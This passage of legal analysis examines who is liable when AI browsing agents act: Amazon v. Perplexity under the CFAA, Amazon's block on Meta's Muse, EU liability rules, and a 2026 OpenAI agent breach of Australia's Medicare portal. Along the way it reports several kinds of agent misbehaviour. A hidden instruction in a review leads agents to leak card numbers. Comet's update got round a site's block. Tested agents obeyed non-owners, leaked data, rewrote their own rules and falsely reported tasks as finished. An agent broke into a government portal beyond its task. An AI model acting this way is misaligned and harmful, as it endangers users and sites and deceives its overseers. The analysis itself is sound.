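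On 4 August 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges applied that reading to Comet. They first found that Perplexity's own computers didn't enter Amazon's, because only the user's browser contacts Amazon. For the technical details they relied on *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and three other organisations. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the brief's description was consistent with what Amazon and Perplexity had told the court.

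The judges also rejected the argument that Perplexity entered Amazon's computers by means of the Assistant. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation, and they held that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool that the user enters with. Perplexity doesn't enter just by receiving her screenshots and sending back instructions.

This second step is less secure than the first, because even if the Assistant is only a tool, someone still has to decide whose tool it is. Perplexity compared it to Safari, which can fill in an address at checkout without anyone saying that Apple visited the store. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers do much more than fill in a form, because they determine how the Assistant navigates the store. The judges didn't decide whether Perplexity's comparison holds.

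The judges could resolve doubt with the rule of lenity, under which a court reads an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. The rule matters in civil CFAA cases too, because the statute has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity broke the law whenever a customer sent the Assistant to Amazon, that customer might be guilty of helping. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress had wanted this. One of them had already worried about "unintended consequences" at the June hearing (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*).

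Both companies had relied on earlier cases about Facebook, but neither case fitted well. The law firms Ropes & Gray and Cooley explain how the judges distinguished them. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the main difference is the route that messages took.

| Case | What the software did | Who contacted the site | Result under the CFAA |
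|---|---|---|---|
| *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) | Brought social media accounts together and caused messages to go out on Facebook | The company's own systems | The company was liable |
| *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) | A browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to the user | The user's browser | The extension did not access Meta's servers |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) | The Assistant reads the screen and acts on instructions from Perplexity | The user's browser | Amazon is unlikely to show access by Perplexity |

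The Assistant is more active than BrandTotal's extension because it clicks as well as reads. But the judges in *Power Ventures* focused mostly on authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook, so the Ninth Circuit was free to examine access more closely in 2026.

Perplexity's position was harder to defend under California's law, which defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, and also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed. The judges answered that the law still concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person is the user. That is not entirely convincing, because two parties can cause the same access. The shopper asks for a printer, and Perplexity's servers choose the clicks that lead to one.

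Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade them either. They reasoned that customers would blame the Assistant for choosing a poor product, because the customers had decided to use it. They also found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited, and thought an injunction would restrict consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

The decision is narrower than some of the coverage suggested. Rijo's summary describes agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar", but the judges considered two statutes and one product. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that they didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had proved its loss. They assessed only Amazon's chance of winning on the evidence so far. They wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, meaning for a civil wrong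 other than breach of contract.

### Why it matters whose server makes the request

*Power Ventures* is still good law. Facebook's users had agreed to let Power Ventures use their accounts, but the Ninth Circuit held that their permission was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stop. The court compared the company to someone who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box but is banned from the bank.

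Whose permission counts can depend on whose computer accesses the account. *Power Ventures* gives a site a strong CFAA claim against a company that uses its own machine to access a customer's account after the site has refused it permission. The August ruling makes such a claim unlikely to succeed when the access comes from the customer's machine. Suppose the small company offered two versions of its shopping assistant, one in the shopper's own browser and one in a remote browser on the company's server. Both could place the same order at the same speed through the same account, but the retailer would have a much better CFAA case over the remote version, though no court has settled how the August reasoning applies to that version.

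Drawing the line here is defensible. The CFAA is meant to stop people breaking into computers, and a developer can find out in advance which machine connects to which, but would have more trouble predicting how a court would measure an agent's autonomy. The technical test still doesn't give developers complete certainty, because the judges also said that a different degree of control by the developer might change the result.

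The distinction also gives builders an incentive to choose a design that carries less legal risk under the CFAA but can be more dangerous for the user. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents use. A builder that follows this advice will favour agents that run in the user's own browser, where a hijacked agent can reach more of her accounts than it could in a fresh remote browser.

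On 18 August, Amazon asked a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case, according to Yona (2026). It argued that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review and that their ruling should not "occupy the field" when so few cases existed, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

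Amazon then attacked the factual basis of the ruling. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how its own servers worked (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If Amazon can prove this, it could matter a great deal, because the judges relied on an account of what those servers do.

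At a hearing on 20 November, Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended lawsuit. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the judge indicated at least one claim, about Perplexity's employees "doing the tinkering", might be viable. Such a claim could fit the appeals court's reasoning, because an employee who tests the Assistant on Amazon is a user acting for Perplexity.

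On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported that the judge had narrowed the lawsuit but let Amazon continue with its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads. Amazon must still prove those claims. The mobile version could matter because it may work differently from the desktop browser. If Perplexity's servers load Amazon's pages instead of the phone, the main fact behind the August ruling would not hold for the mobile version.

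### Amazon's case and Perplexity's

Amazon describes the dispute as one about entering its property. In its original complaint, it called Perplexity an intruder and argued that using "code rather than a lockpick" made no difference, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*. Amazon warned in its request for a rehearing that the August ruling weakened site owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

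A customer of an online store can permit an agent to see her orders, but she can't accept a slower site or a data leak on behalf of everyone else who uses the store. The site's operators will also find it harder to investigate what went wrong if they don't know an agent was present.

Amazon is less persuasive when it treats every difference in the shopping experience as an injury, because a customer who uses an agent may want to avoid advertisements and personalised recommendations. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon was trying to stifle competition and promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon does have tools that compete with Comet, including Rufus, which recommends products and manages shopping carts.

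Perplexity bases its argument on the customer's rights over her own account. She may log in, compare prices and buy a printer, so in Perplexity's view her agent may do the same with her permission. The company maintained that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This argument fits ordinary shopping well, but it is less convincing when an agent does things a person couldn't, such as checking the price of every printer in the store once a second.

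The Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed the August decision as legally and technically right because users operate the tool. But EFF was defending a limit on the CFAA, and one can accept that limit and still think agents should identify themselves. Mozilla's support is understandable, since a browser maker has reason to worry about a rule that treats a company as visiting every site its software opens.

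The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute were more concerned with people outside the dispute. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) warned that Amazon's interpretation of the CFAA would chill journalism and research. A reporter may need automated tools to check whether a site shows different prices to different customers, and the site's owner may not want anyone to check. If ignoring the owner's wishes were a computer crime, the reporter would risk prosecution as well as a closed account. This is a strong reason to read the CFAA narrowly, but it has little bearing on whether a shop may refuse an agent by other means.

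SCC Online's list of lawyers shows that trade associations for software companies, retailers, airlines and news publishers also filed briefs. Their members have different things to protect. An airline, for example, has seats that an agent could hold without buying.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has published a note on user agents (browsers and similar programs) that describes a browser as acting for its user and owing duties to her. This partly supports Perplexity. If a browser is supposed to be loyal to its user, a site shouldn't expect it to put the site's commercial interests first.

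But a duty to the user doesn't oblige a site to admit her agent. A lawyer must be loyal to a client and still has to follow the court's rules. Loyalty also means that the agent should send its maker no more than the task needs, and that the maker shouldn't claim broad rights over the rest. The Assistant sends Perplexity's servers pictures of whatever is on the page, which may include a customer's address and past orders. In its letter, Amazon raised a concern about this that Perplexity's own users might share.

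### Amazon blocks Muse

On Sunday 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's new AI assistant Muse, without waiting for the courts. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the product. People who had sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

Amazon told reporters that Meta had never said Muse would visit the store, that Muse didn't identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it keeps them in secure storage where the agent can use them without seeing them. Constantin reports both accounts without reconciling them. They could both be true, since a system can store a password that its model never reads, and Amazon may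 object to the storage.

An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. The comparison works for an app that advertises a restaurant's menu and takes a share of each order. It fits less well when a customer already has an account and wants help using it. That customer is more like someone who sends a friend to collect her dinner, and few restaurants would ask whether the friend had permission.

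The block also shows how much power a site has without the CFAA. Amazon recognised Muse even though, by Amazon's account, it didn't announce itself, and the message reached customers before any judge had considered the matter. The August ruling doesn't require a site to let an agent in. But a block may not last. Comet's update got round Amazon's barrier in a day. A large retailer can keep responding to such updates, but a small shop probably can't.

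### What a site can enforce by contract

In a footnote to the August opinion, the judges wrote that the outcome doesn't impair Amazon's ability to regulate access "via private terms of service for its users". Such terms are a contract, which ordinarily binds only the people who have agreed to it.

| Party | Has it agreed to the site's terms? | What the site can try |
|---|---|---|
| User | Usually, when she opened an account | Warn her, close the account or sue for breach |
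| Application builder | Only if it has accepted the terms itself, for example to test its agent | Sue for breach if it has, or bring a tort claim |
| Model provider | Usually not | A tort claim, but with a weaker connection to the visit |

The shopper is therefore the easiest party to take legal action against. The retailer could close her account, and she might lose her order history and any store credit. Suing her would make little sense, because the retailer would have to prove a loss even though it had just made a sale by selling her a printer. The threat might also fail to change her behaviour if she has never read the ban.

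A site is more likely to win against a company that accepted its terms and then broke them. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data from LinkedIn's site was not access without authorisation under the CFAA. But when the case went back to the trial court, that court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. Ropes & Gray reports that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. The two companies agreed to that judgment, so the amount is weak evidence of what a court would award after a trial.

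If the builder never accepted the site's terms, the site can try to show that the builder deliberately led customers to break the terms they had accepted, which lawyers call tortious interference. It could also claim trespass to chattels, meaning interference with its property, here its servers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also lists a claim under the federal ban on bypassing technical protections for copyrighted works. Each claim requires proof of more than an unwelcome visit. Proof that the builder designed an update to defeat the site's block would help the site much more than proof that the agent opens pages as any browser does.

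Ticketmaster's lawsuit against RMG suggests how such a case might go. RMG's software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets, and Ticketmaster won on several legal theories in 2007. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, discusses the case in his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. He had always understood that the brokers ran the software themselves while RMG kept helping, for instance by relaying their requests through many addresses to reduce blocking. If the user is the one acting, perhaps Ticketmaster should have sued the brokers. If RMG's continuing help made it responsible, Amazon might still win against Perplexity on other grounds.

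Goldman also sees a problem with using contracts to control access. If sites keep adding conditions to ordinary visits, people could break agreements without knowing it, and they can't check whether they have permission before opening every page. Yet Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and he asks why the law shouldn't back them up. He finds no easy answer, because site owners need the power to refuse hostile visitors but will also claim more power than they need.

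Before the assistant visits a retailer known to ban agents, the small company's application could tell the shopper about the ban and the risk to her account, and offer to find the printer elsewhere. It shouldn't offer to disguise the assistant. The shopper can decide to risk her own account, but her consent doesn't give the company a good reason to defeat the retailer's block.

### When the agent clicks "I agree"

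The shopper accepted her retailer's terms herself. If the assistant finds a cheaper printer at a shop where she has no account, it may have to open one and tick a box to accept terms that neither she nor the small company has seen.

American law generally allows software to make a contract. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court cannot reject a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Both laws long predate AI browsing agents, but their wording is broad enough to include them.

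The hard part is deciding which of the terms the assistant accepts should count as accepted by the shopper. If she asked for a printer and approved the order, a court could reasonably hold her to the ordinary conditions of sale. It would have less reason to hold her to a paid membership that the assistant also accepted but she never requested. Terms that waive her right to go to court are somewhere in between, because they often come with a purchase but she might have refused them if she had known. The assistant could even put her in breach immediately by ticking a box that promises no AI agent will use the account.

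In the Singapore case *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs running unattended exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the Quoine platform. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that a mistake had made the contracts void. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Because the programs could only follow their instructions, the judges looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the programs, and found no sign that he had meant to exploit such an error.

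That method is difficult to apply to a browsing agent. The small company's programmers don't know which shop the assistant will choose or which terms it will find there, and the model may not behave the same way twice. Looking at the shopper's instructions would be a better start, but nobody can infer her view of arbitration from "buy a laser printer for under $250".

In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether a site's terms can restrict automated visits. PR Aviation, a Dutch price-comparison business, collected flight data automatically from Ryanair's website. Visitors had to tick a box accepting Ryanair's terms, which banned that practice for commercial purposes. The court held that EU database law didn't stop Ryanair from imposing such limits on a database that the law didn't protect, though national contract law still applied.

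*Ryanair* gives European sites some support for enforcing their terms, but PR Aviation was collecting data for its own business, not acting inside a customer's account at her request. A European court could treat a customer's agent differently, especially if consumer law protects her against the term in question. It would also have to decide whether she accepts the terms when her agent ticks the box.

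The small company can avoid much of this uncertainty by having the assistant stop at the "accept terms" box. Google's safety system already treats accepting legal terms as an action that may need the user's confirmation. A useful confirmation screen would link to the terms and list any subscription, cancellation fee or ban on agents, because a shopper who sees only "Accept terms?" will probably click yes.

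## Who answers when an agent causes harm

Confirmation screens will prevent some bad orders but not all. Someone has to bear the loss from the rest, and a rule assigning that loss also affects how much care each party takes beforehand.

The best-known answer from law and economics is that the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, a party lawyers call the "cheapest cost avoider". Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The aim is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention.

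American negligence law has a related test, from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L* (*B* < *P* × *L*). Unlike Calabresi's principle, which compares several parties, Hand's test applies to one party's precaution.

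The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that when people can bargain easily, they tend to arrange for the cheapest precaution, whatever the legal rule. The model provider and the small company behind the shopping assistant can bargain because they already have a contract. The retailer has no contract with either of them, so the legal rule matters most for harm between the retailer and the other two.

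### Three accidents

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 assistants read the hidden line in the printer review in a year and 100 of them send a card number to the thief, at an average loss of $500. The retailer could halve the thefts by spending $5,000 to show all reviews as plain text. A builder could spend $20,000 on a check that releases card details only to a checkout the shopper has approved, which would stop 90% of the thefts from its own assistants.

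| Who takes precautions | Spent on prevention | Remaining thefts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| The retailer | $5,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 |
| One builder that makes all the assistants | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Ten builders that each write their own check | $200,000 | $5,000 | $205,000 |

If one company makes all the assistants, it is the cheapest preventer even though the retailer's fix costs less, but if ten companies make them, the retailer is the cheapest. However, each builder's check also protects its customers on every other site, while the retailer's fix protects only its own visitors. The model provider might prevent the harm more cheaply than either if one improvement to its classifiers covered all ten builders. Nobody has the figures to determine which of the three is the cheapest preventer across the whole web.

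The principle at least rules out the shopper, who can't see white text on a white background. The thief ought to pay, but nobody is likely to find him. In the United States, federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, so her bank or a merchant would probably absorb most of the loss. That protects her but gives the builder little reason to add the check.

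Responsibility for the mistaken purchase is easier to assign. The company could easily have caught the inkjet by comparing the order with the shopper's request. If she forgot to mention the narrow shelf, she was best placed to prevent the mistake. A request for "a good printer" falls between these cases, because she could have been more specific and the assistant could have asked. The $50 limit may not help her here, since she did authorise the assistant to buy something.

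Responsibility for overloading a site depends on how many agents cause the overload. If one misconfigured price monitor floods a shop's server, its builder could have prevented the problem with a simple limit on requests. If a thousand agents from different builders each send a modest number of requests at the same moment, only the shop can see the total, so making the builders liable would punish them for harm they had no way to notice.

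The principle also assumes that the liable party can pay. A company with $30,000 can lose no more from a $3 million claim than from a $30,000 one. Legislators could require builders to carry insurance, or let victims claim from the model provider, which has more money but may have been less able to prevent the harm.

### Whoever chose last

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a different answer by following the chain of choices. He uses Promise Theory, which models independent actors by what each commits itself to do and starts from the rule that nobody can make a promise on someone else's behalf. He argues that whoever receives something is therefore responsible for accepting it. The model provider is responsible for accepting a prompt and answering it. The company that assembled the agent is responsible for acting on the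 answer, because it could have chosen not to. The agent's owner has "ultimate responsibility" for the agent, and the user has the final responsibility for having used the whole chain.

This argument fits browsing agents quite well, since the model only proposes a click and the builder's code carries it out. It is a much less convincing reason to hold the user responsible, because the user is the furthest downstream and knows the least. Burgess thinks that terms and conditions pass responsibility for safe use to the user, though he concedes that people often accept them "with only half a thought". He also allows that a negligent provider or builder could take more of the blame.

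Owners may also have less control than his argument requires. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break live agents built with OpenClaw. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and some had administrator rights. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners and disclosed sensitive information. Some used up computing resources without limit. The agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions, so an owner who had written sensible rules could end up answering for an agent that no longer had them.

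The study doesn't show how common these failures are, because the researchers were looking for failures and few consumer products give an agent that much freedom. But it weakens the idea that someone should answer for everything an agent does just because they set it up.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU AI Act sets duties that apply before any harm occurs. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that the Act divides these duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. In the printer example, the small company would be a system provider. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, such as a firm whose purchasing department buys printers with the assistant. The shopper isn't a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. The Act gives no role to the retailer whose site the agent visits.

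| Role | Main duties that bear on agents | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do | Since August 2025 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Also test the model against attack, reduce systemic risks and protect the model from theft | Since August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks over the system's life; make it accurate, robust and secure | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
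| Deployer of a high-risk system | Monitor the system and keep logs | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

In June 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to dates that depend on the type of system. So for now, the model provider has the most detailed binding duties of anyone in the chain.

The postponed duties may never apply to the shopping assistant. A system is high-risk only if it is one of certain regulated products or helps keep one safe, or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. None of the eight covers buying printers. A general browsing agent is harder to classify because it can both shop and sort job applications, and the second task does fall within one of those areas.

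The European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the other materials showed that those uses were feasible and foreseeable. This is sensible, because otherwise a builder could advertise an agent for every task and disclaim the risky ones in the small print.

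A customer can also turn a low-risk system into a high-risk one. If an employer adapted the shopping assistant to choose between job candidates, the employer would take on the duties of a system provider. The small company would then have to give the employer documentation, disclose known limitations and provide access for testing, unless it had "clearly specified", for instance in a contract, that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk use.

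*Regulating AI Agents* criticises the Act for requiring the least of deployers, who choose an agent's tools, permissions and environment and so may have the most control over it. This criticism is strongest for businesses that configure their own agents, because in a consumer product the builder makes most of these choices. The article's other criticism, which applies directly to the small company, is that a model provider must give builders a "good understanding" of its model but might offer only general warnings, and the Act gives builders few ways to demand more. A builder that hasn't been told about a weakness in the model isn't the party best placed to prevent the resulting harm.

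Regulators enforce the Act mostly through orders and fines. It doesn't give the shopper a claim for her money. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Software as a product

The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive, which lets people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The new version covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on a remote server.

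The small company would be the manufacturer of the shopping assistant. The model provider could also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component, and the victim could claim the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from its importer or EU representative. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a paid product is liable for the product.

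Victims also get help proving their claims. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. Courts consider security when deciding whether a product is defective, and a manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise while it still controls the updates.

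However, the directive would do little in any of the three accidents. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so neither the stolen money nor the unwanted inkjet would normally qualify. Only people can claim, not companies, so the retailer couldn't recover the cost of an overloaded server. The directive would be more likely to apply if an agent meant to tidy someone's online storage deleted her family photographs.

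A directive also has to become national law before a consumer can rely on it against a company. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass that law. In a country that is late, a consumer may have to rely on the older rules, which did not make clear whether software was a product.

### Blaming the AI, or the contract

A California law called AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence in 2024, when Air Canada claimed that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares.

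Under AB 316, a defendant can still dispute that its system caused the harm or that anyone could have foreseen it. The law prevents the small company from blaming the assistant, but the company can argue that the model provider, the retailer or the shopper was at fault. The Ninth Circuit's view in *Amazon v. Perplexity* that Comet's Assistant is the user's tool could even help a company blame its own customer.

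Contracts decide much of the remaining liability between the companies. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users, for example, limited its liability to $100 or what the user had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. If the shopper had bought her assistant on such terms, the cap might not cover the price of the printer.

Large providers commonly promise in their business contracts to defend customers against claims that the model's output infringes copyright. They don't usually promise to pay when an agent buys the wrong thing or follows a hidden instruction. A builder may also have to reimburse the provider for claims that arise from the builder's data or from a breach of the usage terms. The cheapest-preventer principle would recommend roughly the reverse for a flaw in the model, since only the provider can fix it.

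A contract can't remove every liability. The EU directive doesn't let a manufacturer exclude its liability to an injured person by contract, and European consumer law makes unfair terms unenforceable. A liability cap in the shopper's contract also doesn't bind the retailer, so the small company couldn't rely on it if the retailer proved a legal claim for its overloaded server. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that software companies in the United States moved risk to end users who had little practical control over it. Zhang and Xu's scheme would prevent some of this shift by making the agent provider answer for actions beyond the user's authority.

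### An agent in Medicare's portal

A 2026 incident in Australia tested who detects harm and who tells the affected site. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath using nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released on 23 November.

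| Australian date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
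| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI, not the site, detected the breach, and only in a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took about four weeks to email the agency, at an inbox for public tip-offs that the agency checked once a day. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, relaying Guardian Australia, adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and the subject hadn't come up. So the company had a much more direct way to tell the government than that inbox.

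OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*, citing the BBC, reports his explanation that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for forbidden internet use, and notifies the affected party even before it fully understands what happened. OpenAI notified the government of New South Wales within 48 hours when another breach affected it the week before the hearing.

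That improvement is good evidence that earlier notice had been possible. It also suggests that OpenAI could have prevented the breach with the least effort, or at least with little, since it was able to add monitoring within weeks of the discovery. The agency could also have prevented the breach by finding the weakness in its portal first, but it would have had to protect the portal against everyone, while OpenAI only had to watch its own agents.

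The case is a poor guide to how often consumer products do such things, because the agent was internal and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. The hardest question about blame also didn't arise, because OpenAI had trained the model, built the application and set the task. If three separate companies had held those roles, each could have waited for another to send the email.

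Nobody is likely to be penalized. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news report, says the agent broke no current law and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation doesn't show that the breach was lawful. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the hack minor.

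On 10 November Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. It didn't publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't judge how the review divided the blame between OpenAI and the agency. The review recommended only that the government "consider" making reporting mandatory, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), but Albanese presented mandatory reporting as a decision. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says he plans to introduce legislation in 2027, along with a regulator that can impose significant penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to tell victims.

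The government will also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know "the computer was loaded". This resembles California's approach, but a criminal offence would need to state clearly whose failure counts. A law written with OpenAI's internal tests in mind could easily leave unclear whether a small builder or the company that trained its model had failed to prevent the harm.

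HeadTopics also reports that companies which notify in time are expected to get some protection from penalties. That trade is reasonable because a site can't limit the damage from a visit it doesn't know about. It would be less reasonable if the companies were also protected from paying compensation, since the site would then lose that money in exchange for being notified.

### Shares of responsibility from an agent's records

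If several parties contributed to a harm, a court may want to divide the loss among them. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose calculating each party's share from a detailed record of the agent's steps. They start with how much a party *p* contributed to the harm:

κ(*p*) = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, if *p*'s relevant decisions had been neutralised)

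A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ(*p*) if a reasonably informed party in its position should have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. This standard is meant to stop companies from escaping blame by not looking for problems. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as standards bodies or regulators, that could have closed the gap but didn't.

Suppose the theft in the printer example was certain given what happened. Suppose also that replaying the assistant's run shows that a better-trained model would have cut the probability to 20%, and a check in the small company's code would have cut it to 10%. Then κ is 0.8 for the model provider and 0.9 for the company. If both should have foreseen the theft and no institution was at fault, the provider's share is 47% and the company's is 53%.

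The formula gives the ratio between the two companies' shares, but it doesn't set how much to leave for institutions, so it can't determine either company's share. If institutions get 20%, the companies' shares fall to 38% and 42%, and these numbers satisfy the rules equally well.

The formula gives a stranger result when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two price monitors flood a shop's server at the same time, and either alone would have crashed it, the server still crashes when one is removed. Both therefore get a κ of zero, and all the responsibility goes to institutions. Courts have long had ways to hold both parties liable in such cases, and the formula would need something similar.

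Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent doing tasks in WebArena, a set of practice websites. A monitor sorts the agent's recent steps into states and scores each one for the risk that the run will fail. Searching for something that doesn't match the task scored 0.510 and typically happened a quarter of the way through a run. Leaving for an outside search engine scored 0.434 and typically happened about 40% of the way through. Entering login details scored only 0.099.

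They attribute the bad search to the developer of the agent's tool, who should have limited what the tool retrieves, and the outside search to the platform operator, who should have restricted where the agent could go. The agent's developer bears some responsibility for not testing how the parts worked together. The user's responsibility is negligible unless she authorised the behaviour or someone told her about the risk.

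The monitor can give an early warning, which would help a builder that wants to pause a run before the agent buys something. It is much weaker evidence of responsibility, because a state that often comes before failure hasn't necessarily caused it. One of the warning states, with a score of 0.548, is an agent meeting a message such as "out of stock", and the agent didn't cause the shortage. When the researchers conclude that the platform operator should have prevented an agent from leaving for a search engine, they rely on their own view of each party's duties, not on the record.

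The example also doesn't assign anyone a percentage of responsibility, because the parties would first have to agree on how much weight to give to considerations such as technical standards, regulation and professional duty. Hu and colleagues expect disagreement about these weights and think it is better to have it in the open. That is fair, but they want the weights settled before anyone uses the agent, which requires the parties to know each other. The visited site isn't one of the parties in their example, and a retailer that has never heard of the assistant can't negotiate its share of responsibility for a future accident.

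Records are worth keeping even if nobody can turn them into percentages. They can show whether the model followed the hidden line, whether the builder's code asked the shopper to approve, and what she saw when she did. Code outside the model has to write them, because some agents that Shapira and colleagues tested reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. A builder may want to keep as few records as possible because they could be used against it, but under the EU directive a court could also hold missing evidence against it. Records also help the victims of harm that nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI could find the June breach in August only because it still had the runs to search.
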